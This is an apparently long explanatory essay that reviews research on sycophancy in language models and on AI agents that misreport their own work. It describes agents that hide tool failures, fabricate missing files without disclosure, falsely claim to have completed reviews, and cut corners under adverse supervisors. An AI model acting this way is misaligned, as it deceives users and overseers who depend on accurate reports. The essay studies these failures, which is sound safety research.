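Researchers don't use the ratings from these experiments to train chatbots, so the comparisons that developers use for preference training are more direct evidence. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, analyzed such comparisons, and their analysis became the standard case for blaming raters for sycophancy. As Lee summarizes their results, both people and reward models more often chose answers that matched the user's opinion. They also sometimes chose a persuasively written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Optimizing answers for the reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

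Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how often raters preferred answers that agreed with a user's claim when the claim did not deserve it. A language model graded each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user) and also judged whether the claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model matched the human majority 92% of the time on whether an answer's agreement was inappropriate. The researchers then calculated the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The table shows this difference in percentage points for the three collections of ratings.

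| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small. In each collection, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, because raters should prefer an answer that confirms a correct fact.

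The figure for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena is the worrying one. It fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as Chatbot Arena's users do. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the answer that challenged the claim.

On Chatbot Arena, the preference was stronger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8). In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only pretended to be the user, it was weaker when the stakes were high (2.9 points) than when they were low (12.5). This contrast tentatively supports the conjecture, since the collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

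These figures don't separate the effect of agreement from other differences between two answers. A rater might have chosen an agreeable answer because it was also clearer or more useful. A reward model can still learn to favor agreement from such choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if a dataset contains many valid claims, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model that agreement in general is rewarded.

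Sharma and colleagues used part of HH-RLHF, which shows the largest overall gap of the three datasets, so the newer study narrows their conclusion more than it contradicts it. Raters lean towards agreement, but usually only slightly, and whether they reward unwarranted agreement depends on who they are and what they were asked to do. Even a small lean can matter, because preference training can amplify it.

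### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company trains a model on its users' reactions. ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering after the company released the update on April 25, 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and published accounts of what had gone wrong, on April 29 and May 2.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As Lee recounts, the company said that this had weakened an older reward signal that had limited sycophancy, and that users' feedback can itself favor agreeable answers. It added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations might sometimes make the effect worse.

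According to the second account, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test that specifically measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the favorable results. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

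The testers did report their concern to people who could act on it, but the company gave more weight to a measure of how much users liked the model. A sycophantic model will tend to do well on such a measure, so the company should have given the good result less weight.

The episode is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal itself. OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, thought each might have contributed, and published no experiment separating their effects. The complaints that followed also show that users as a group did not simply want more flattery. A thumbs-up rates one answer, and a single compliment may be welcome, but users who saw ChatGPT praise nearly everything could tell that its praise meant little.

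## Measurements of sycophancy at each stage of training

If evaluators' approval makes assistants sycophantic, sycophancy should rise during preference training, when evaluators' choices first affect the model. If models instead absorb habits of deference from human writing and example answers, sycophancy should appear earlier. Companies usually release only the finished assistant, but a few developers also publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at the end of each stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same sycophancy test and see at which stage the score rises.

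### Three open model families

Yang and colleagues tested the checkpoints of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used SycEval, ELEPHANT and a set of opinion questions that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022. In these questions, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with the user about half the time.

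The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as sycophantic. A base model is one that has been through pretraining only.

| Test | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
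| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score on all three tests of OLMo 3 and on the opinion questions for Tülu 3, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but not in the other five comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

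The 92% figure makes the case look stronger than it is, because the base models already had high scores. On the opinion questions, Tülu 3's score rose 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of preference training. Preference training contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

ELEPHANT provides the best evidence that sycophancy originates early in training. Fine-tuning raised its sycophancy scores by 27 to 35 points, while preference training changed them by at most four. Comforting users and avoiding direct advice both rose sharply at fine-tuning in every model family, but the base models already often accepted questionable assumptions.

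The SycEval results fit neither explanation well, since the base models abandoned correct answers most often and fine-tuning reduced this. Base models often produce malformed replies in conversation, so some of these reversals may reflect confusion rather than sycophancy. The largest late increase, an 11.7-point rise in OLMo 3's opinion score, is also puzzling because it came in a final stage that the model's developers built around rewards a program can check.

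Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it gave the answer a user wanted and when it gave the other answer, then measured how strongly each training example produced the same difference. In two of the three model families, the average fine-tuning example scored about as high as the average preference example, or higher. The models were also trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from fine-tuning.

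This is weaker evidence than the test scores. The highest-scoring datasets were full of words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may have partly detected a cheerful tone. Counting examples also assumes that a fine-tuning example and a preference pair have similar effects, and a study of OLMo 3 suggests they don't.

### Preference training without human raters

The main evidence for the opposite view comes from OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of the model 1,000 factual questions that every checkpoint could answer correctly. The user then objected in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training, and the rate stayed about the same after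 the final stage.

Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval for the same preference stage. The rebuttals in SycEval include arguments and citations, and the fine-tuned model already gave in to them 60% of the time. Blank and colleagues mostly used objections without arguments, which the fine-tuned model usually withstood.

For nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers took one answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, and labeled the large model's answer as better without anyone comparing the two. For most of the remaining pairs, another AI model, GPT-4.1, chose the better answer. A jump in sycophancy at preference training is therefore not necessarily caused by raters who reward agreement.

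The large Qwen model was generally more capable, but it capitulated 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on pairs of their answers moves a model towards whatever distinguishes the large model from the tiny one. Similarly, a new employee told to be more like the partners and less like the interns might pick up the partners' habit of giving in to clients.

Blank and colleagues tested this by retraining the fine-tuned checkpoint. Its capitulation rate reached 35% when they labeled the large model's answers as preferred, and fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio of the two teachers' capitulation rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

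The training pairs did not reward agreement in any obvious way. By one automated count, 5.9% of the winning answers endorsed the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of the losing ones. When just one of the two answers endorsed a false assumption, that answer won only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for capitulation didn't reduce it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports failing to find the source in the data, using a different filter.

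Tülu 3's developers had an AI judge choose between answers from a varied pool of models, and capitulation fell slightly during preference training. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs of answers from the large and tiny Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled.

The stage at which sycophancy appears therefore does not reliably indicate its cause. Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when no one has approved of a sycophantic answer. Evaluators' approval can still contribute. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, judging criteria that stressed supportive values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played those values down.

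### Gap, push and flip

Most of these tests count how often a model changes its answer. That number depends on how strongly the user influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to measure the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five model families.

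A model assigns a probability to each possible answer before it chooses one. The researchers read off these probabilities with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and calculated three things:

- The gap is the natural logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by the probability of the answer the user suggests. A large gap means that the model holds its answer firmly.
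- The push is how much the gap shrinks when the user makes the claim.
- A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable one. The push then has to be at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia, and the user says, "I think the answer is Sydney." With invented figures for two models, the calculation looks like this:

| | Base model | Released model |
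|---|---|---|
| Canberra and Sydney before the claim | 60% and 15% | 97% and 1% |
| Gap before | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Canberra and Sydney after the claim | 30% and 55% | 81% and 17% |
| Gap after | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Push | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Flip? | Yes | No |

A test that counts flips would score the released model as less sycophantic, even though the user's claim influenced it more. Yao and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. Training after the base stage made models between two and twenty times firmer, depending on the family and the questions, without making them much more accurate. When the user's claim came with the question, the firmer models flipped less often than their base versions, but the claim influenced them at least as much.

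A model that is less likely to give in to pushback is also harder to correct when it is wrong. A manager who points out a real mistake in the assistant's summary of the test log has to argue harder to get the assistant to fix it.

### Deference first, capitulation later

Every base model deferred to claims in the question, and the source of a claim affected the base models in much the same way as it affected the finished assistants. The base models deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and more to a user who insisted than to one who hedged. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each model family on four sets of questions, and the difference was in the same direction for the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases.

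Simply mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", produced between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, so part of that effect is not social deference. In base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by only about one point more than a simple mention did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Later training widened this difference to between two and four points in three model families, but left it roughly unchanged in models built on Llama 3.1.

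Capitulation followed a different pattern. After the model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested kept most of their answers, and almost all of those they had held firmly. Every later checkpoint gave up its answers more often than its base version did, even among answers held equally firmly. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly.

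Capitulation was already present after fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, it was highest at the fine-tuned checkpoint and fell with preference training, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. The other two studies similarly found that preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to capitulate when users objected and OLMo 3 more likely. Whether preference training reduces or increases capitulation depends on how developers carry it out.

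The distinction between deference and capitulation explains some earlier disagreements. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already sided with opinions in the prompt, which is deference. In 2025, Jiseung Hong and colleagues reported that training after the base stage made assistants worse at holding their position under repeated pushback, which is capitulation. Yao and colleagues argue that both findings are correct for the behavior each study measured.

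Findings on base models still conflict. The base models in Yang and colleagues' study abandoned 59 to 78% of their correct answers on SycEval. But SycEval uses several rebuttals and has an AI judge grade free-form replies, whereas Yao and colleagues sent one short objection and recorded a single-letter answer. Base models may resist a bare objection but follow an argument.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion about misleading cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. The base version of Llama 3.1 flipped 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the finished assistant. Three other model families showed a similar contrast, and the researchers attribute the susceptibility to cues mainly to later training. But a flip can occur only when the model first answers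 the question correctly, so a base model that handled the prompts badly would also have few flips. Yao and colleagues found that base models flipped more often than their finished versions, so measuring how often cues change answers does not fully reconcile the two studies.

Neither explanation given at the start of this section accounts for all the evidence. Models show a weak form of deference before anyone has rated an answer. Capitulation mostly appears later, but developers can produce it by training a model on example answers alone.

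### Small models and borrowed data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their study on models with up to 72 billion. The push didn't shrink with size, and a base model with 70 billion parameters was still less firm than a finished assistant with 8 billion. The larger models did give more weight to the professor relative to the user. These checks only covered claims made along with the question, so they don't show whether capitulation develops the same way during the training of large models.

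The leading laboratories do not publish their intermediate checkpoints or full training recipes, so outsiders can measure how sycophantic a released Claude or GPT model is but cannot tell which stage of training made it so.

Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data in the open recipes. Raters could therefore have indirectly influenced the example answers that a new model learned from, even before its own preference training.

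Sycophancy in a base model doesn't prove that the model learned it from human writing, because pretraining text can also come from earlier assistants. The base version of Qwen2.5 was the one exception in Gupta and colleagues' study, with 5,580 flips compared with 3,680 for the finished assistant. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the exception but could not test it.

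### Training models to be warm

A study of warmth comes closest to testing whether concern for the recipient makes assistants less truthful.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound more caring. They instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or accuracy, then trained the five models on the rewritten replies. They tested the models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge.

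The warm models made more errors than the originals on every task. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the largest increase was 8.6 points, on the medical questions. When the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

When the user also said that they felt sad, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals, compared with 7.4 points more when the user made no personal remark. Happiness and anger had no significant effect on this gap. It narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

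Other effects of fine-tuning are unlikely to explain these results. The researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. The warm models gave shorter replies, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points.

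The effect of sadness is consistent with assistants softening the truth out of concern for the user. The errors on ordinary questions are harder to explain this way, because a correct answer to a trivia question wouldn't hurt the user's feelings. A warm style may also come with other habits, such as answering less carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human writing often sacrifices honesty for warmth, or that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because all five models had already been through the usual training.

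It does show that developers can increase sycophancy through example answers alone, with no further preference training. Few of the test questions involved bad news, though. Most were closer to telling a sad user that the Earth is round than to telling an exhausted manager that eleven tests have failed.

### Withheld, never known or changed

The engineer who says "It's tight" knows that the tests failed. An assistant's giving in to a user resembles this kind of employee silence only if the assistant also has the right answer and withholds it. The assistant may instead never have worked out the answer, or it may have revised its estimate because of what the user said.

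Researchers can rule out ignorance as the explanation by counting sycophancy only on questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a similar comparison and calls a switch to the user's answer "sycophantic lying". That label assumes too much, because the users in the test claim expertise, such as a mathematics PhD from Berkeley, and an honest listener might change their mind. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites the argument that a prompt can change what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts itself need not be lying.

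Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether approval matters by varying whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply. They gave four frontier models (two GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models) factual questions along with a user's wrong answer. The user's claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both cases, whereas Bond and Anderson's participants hesitated longest when the recipient could see them.

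The models followed an apparent expert or a lookup tool far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user only somewhat more often than a neutral third party. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time, but Sonnet also accepted the same suggestion from a reliable source much more often (98%, compared with 27% for Opus). Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that models treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

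This suggests that the models' estimates changed, rather than that the models deliberately withheld what they knew, at least for factual questions. However, the researchers told the models in both versions that only factual correctness would affect their score, so neither version gave them a reason to please the user. A habit learned from raters could also persist when no user is present.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, examined the internal computations of three small open models. A model processes its input through a sequence of layers. In Llama 3.1, the user's opinion began to affect the position where the answer forms at around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until about layer 17, so the opinion influenced which answer it retrieved. On this evidence, when a user's remark leads the model to answer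 "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", the model retrieves "Sydney" directly rather than retrieving "Canberra" and then replacing it to please the user.

A bare "Are you sure?" engaged different components, several of which carried the correct answer and seemed to suppress it. This seems more like withholding, because the model still has the correct information while it moves away from it. But the model had given the correct answer earlier in the conversation, so these components may simply have been tracking that answer and steering away from it.

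Yao and colleagues' data on how firmly models held their answers help distinguish revising an estimate from complying. A model that treats an objection as evidence should give up weakly held answers more readily than firmly held ones. Most models did this when the user only expressed doubt. But when the user replied, "I think the answer is B", OLMo 2 abandoned all of its most firmly held answers, and the finished Llama 3.1 and Mistral assistants abandoned nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance because the strength of the model's own view made almost no difference. The finished Qwen2.5 assistant was an exception, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

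These models gave up their answers after an objection, whether or not they had been nearly certain of them. The data can't show whether the models still favored those answers internally afterward, because the researchers measured firmness only before the objection. Firmness also differs from knowledge, as the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 89% but answered only 57 to 71% of the questions correctly on a broad test of knowledge.

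## Tests of whether AI agents report their own failures

An AI agent working alone on a long task is in much the same position as the engineer. It has the test log, but the user usually reads only its final report. A user can look up the capital of Australia to check a chatbot's answer, but can't tell from an agent's report whether it opened all of the hundreds of files it was asked to review.

An AI agent's report is easier to check than an employee's because software can record every file the agent opens and every error it receives. Researchers can then compare that record with the report. By contrast, Snow, Keil and Wallace could only estimate how many project managers' status reports were biased.

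In most of these tests, the user expresses no opinion that the agent could agree with, so a false report of success is not necessarily sycophancy.

### Broken tools and missing files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, took their idea from research on what subordinates tell their superiors, including Athanassiades's 1973 study. They use the term agentic upward deception for an agent that runs into an obstacle, conceals its failure and does something the user didn't ask for without reporting it. Their formal definition is

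Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the full record of what the agent did. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. Despite the word "deception", the formula doesn't mention intent, and an honest mistake would satisfy it too.

The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. The tasks were of five kinds, with 40 of each, and each kind had a different obstacle. The table shows how often the agents did not report the obstacle.

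| Obstacle | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the file | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file opens but lacks the answer | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The file won't open, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

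The figure for the third obstacle counts agents that used the similar file without telling the user. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate for the first obstacle, and Kimi K2 had the highest.

When the file to download didn't exist, the agents in an average of 45% of cases made one up and saved it on the user's computer without saying it was fake. Some then analyzed the fake file as if it were real. GPT-5 often made up files too, but it always labeled them as synthetic, so its rate of undisclosed fabrication was zero. In the first set of tasks, however, it failed to report an unreadable file 62.5% of the time.

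Many of the tasks required a strict format, such as choosing one of several options. An agent limited to replying "A", "B" or "C" can't also say that it failed to open the file. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three models, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. Companies often impose strict formats to make software more reliable, much as they ask project managers to report a project's status as a single color.

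The researchers also told the same three models not to guess or simulate results, and to report problems promptly. They describe the improvement as limited, but silence about failures fell from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. The instruction is worth including because it is easy to add and reduced silence by about 40 to 60%, but the models still gave far too many false reports to be left unsupervised.

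### Whether false reports have become rarer

Guo and colleagues deliberately made their tasks impossible. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead gave 12 more recent models tasks they could finish, such as checking a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within every model's input limit, and the researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

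The agents failed to open every file in 67.9% of runs. The standard was lenient, because reading a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose the gap. Here are the results for five of the models, each tested in 100 runs:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review |
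|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Grok usually did not mention the gap, but it rarely made a false claim. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely than weaker ones to disclose that a review was incomplete.

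The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review difficult. They did this partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior.

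*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of claims that agents had retracted after users objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one mostly accurate report, an agent said "Done" after merging some changes, passing 225 tests and uploading the result, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository.

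Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and found that 22.6% of developers' objections to agents' conduct concerned inaccurate reports. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while objections of all kinds became less frequent per message. The growth was not statistically reliable within either of the two main kinds of programming tool, so a shift from one kind to the other may explain part of it. The larger share also doesn't necessarily mean that agents made more false reports, because objections became less frequent overall and developers can object only to the false reports they notice.

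The strongest evidence of improvement comes from a test Anthropic runs on its own models. The company gives a model the record of a programming session containing failures that a user would probably miss, and asks for a summary. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), Claude Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

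Yet Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews. The two tests may differ in how easy the failure is to see. A failed test leaves an error message in the record, but nothing in the record marks an unopened file, so the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. False summaries of recorded failures have become much rarer, at least in Anthropic's models. There is no good evidence yet of a similar fall in false claims about skipped work, because nobody has given the same realistic tasks to several generations of models.

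### Pressure from supervisors and coworkers

People hide more from a boss they fear. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's conduct also depends on how others treat it. They gave six models 210 simulated office tasks and varied the supervisor's messages, other agents' messages, and the agent's starting memories. Each could be supportive, neutral or adverse, and they tested 16 combinations.

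The researchers scored three kinds of misconduct: leaking confidential information, taking harmful actions, and "production deviation" (appearing to comply while delivering weaker work than the task required). Replacing a supportive supervisor with an adverse one raised the share of runs with any misconduct by 42.7 percentage points, and replacing supportive coworkers with adverse ones raised it by 39.8 points. The share rose for all six models.

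Production deviation is the closest of the three to a false status report. Its rate rose from 26.2% with a protective supervisor to 61.0% with an adverse one, and from 27.2% with protective coworkers to 61.3% with adverse ones. The rate was about 30% when everyone was neutral, so protective messages lowered it only slightly, while adverse messages roughly doubled it. Protective coworkers did not reliably reduce it when the supervisor was adverse.

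These numbers are limited evidence of whether agents report their own failures. False claims of completion were a possible failure in only 43 of the 210 tasks, and the researchers scored them together with poor quality, delay and silent omissions. The adverse supervisors also told the agent to act before getting approval or to disclose restricted material, and adverse coworkers recommended particular shortcuts. Following such instructions or advice is a different problem from being afraid to report a failure.

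Agents may therefore have cut corners because someone told them to. Luo and colleagues caution against attributing human emotions or motives to the agents. A closer test of fear would keep the supervisor's requests identical and vary only how the supervisor had reacted to earlier bad news. If the agent reported failures less often to a supervisor who had reacted angrily, the parallel with employee silence would be much stronger.

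### Concealment, habit or oversight

An agent that reports success after a failure may be concealing what it found. It may instead have a trained habit of producing a finished answer whatever happened, or it may have overlooked the failure. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | Concealment | Habit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool states plainly that it failed | Little change | Little change | Far fewer false reports |
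| The report has a required place for failures | Little change | Far fewer false reports | Little change |
| The agent learns that the user will read the full log | Far fewer false reports | Little change | Little change |

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a particular account. The tool never returned a usable value. The model gave a false answer, or a false reason for not answering, in 14.1% of cases. This never happened when the tool returned an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out.

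That is good evidence for oversight, though the higher figure includes replies that repeated the unusable text as the answer. A user who is told that an account balance is "#Zx!!" will soon notice the error.

However, Guo and colleagues' tools also returned error messages, and their agents often didn't report them. The agent software probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sethi and colleagues found no false replies after an explicit error even when they tested the standard instructions of the software that Guo and colleagues used. The type of question may matter more, since an agent can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question about a file it never read but has no basis for guessing a stranger's bank balance.

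For the second change, Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Misleading replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to check the result, without naming failure as an option, reduced them only to 6.5%. The researchers conclude that the model had no permitted alternative to answering, which fits the habit explanation. But the "OK" or "FAILED" instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including blacked-out values and unreadable text, so it may have helped the model notice failures. Adding the same list to the instruction to check the result would separate the two effects.

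Training could easily teach agents to report work they haven't done. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders who see only the final report may give a lower score to an agent that admits skipping files than to one that claims to have read them all. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The training tasks may also have been easy enough for agents to finish every time. Claims of completion would then always have been accurate, and agents would never have learned to distinguish doing the work from reporting it done.

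*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, where agents declared themselves finished after very little exploration. That second account predicts the opposite, that false claims become more common as the work gets harder, so difficulty can't fully explain them.

Some of Guo and colleagues' logs contain lines such as "Dose found: None", followed by a confident answer that no source supported. In these cases the agent had registered the failure, so simple ignorance doesn't explain the answer. But the log would look the same whether the agent was concealing the failure or answering out of habit.

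*Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal activity associated with concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of concealment. This suggests that models can conceal things, but an agent that forgets to mention three unopened files may be doing something quite different. Researchers could look for the same internal activity while an agent writes a false report of that kind. They could also make the third change in the table and tell some agents that the user will read the full log, which none of these experiments did.

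At least some unreported failures look like oversights. In one session that Yang, He and colleagues describe, an agent reported that its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent examined its own code only after the user complained, and found that the code threw away every command it was supposed to run.

### What a judge model can establish

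Most of these studies used a language model to judge the reports. In the file-review study, software first worked out which files the agent had opened, and the judge only had to decide what the report claimed about them. With that information, a judge can establish that a claim is false, but not that the agent knew it was false. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own check, although it calls a disproved claim of success a "lie".

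Judges also miss false claims. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, judges took long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with only the record of the work before it, and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those that human annotators had identified. When the researchers used a method built around the kinds of false claim they had already catalogued, the same model found 87%, and fewer of its accusations were wrong. A study that gives its judge a vague instruction could therefore seriously underestimate how many false claims agents make.

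A judge can also misjudge an honest agent. Sethi and colleagues' judge marked some refusals as dishonest because the agent had said that its tool couldn't supply the information. The agent was right in those cases, and a human annotator rejected all ten such verdicts in a sample. The researchers therefore dropped 336 of their 1,024 questions from the main analysis.

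## Trials of protecting or rewarding those who admit problems

An engineer who admits to eleven failed tests may be punished for it, and an AI agent that admits failure may get a lower score if its graders prefer reports of success. One remedy is to remove the penalty for admitting a problem, or even to reward the admission. American aviation has done this since 1975, and OpenAI tried a version of it on a language model in 2025.

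### Reports that go to NASA

A pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude without a collision has learned something other pilots could use, but telling the regulator could lead to a fine or a suspended license. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation were not sharing information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting program after the crash, and a few months later it agreed that NASA, which cannot punish pilots, would receive the reports.

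Under the current rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants, can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. NASA removes the strip of the form that identifies the reporter, stamps it and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. It also deletes details that could identify others involved. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, and it states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

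The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. It may still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their certificate if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

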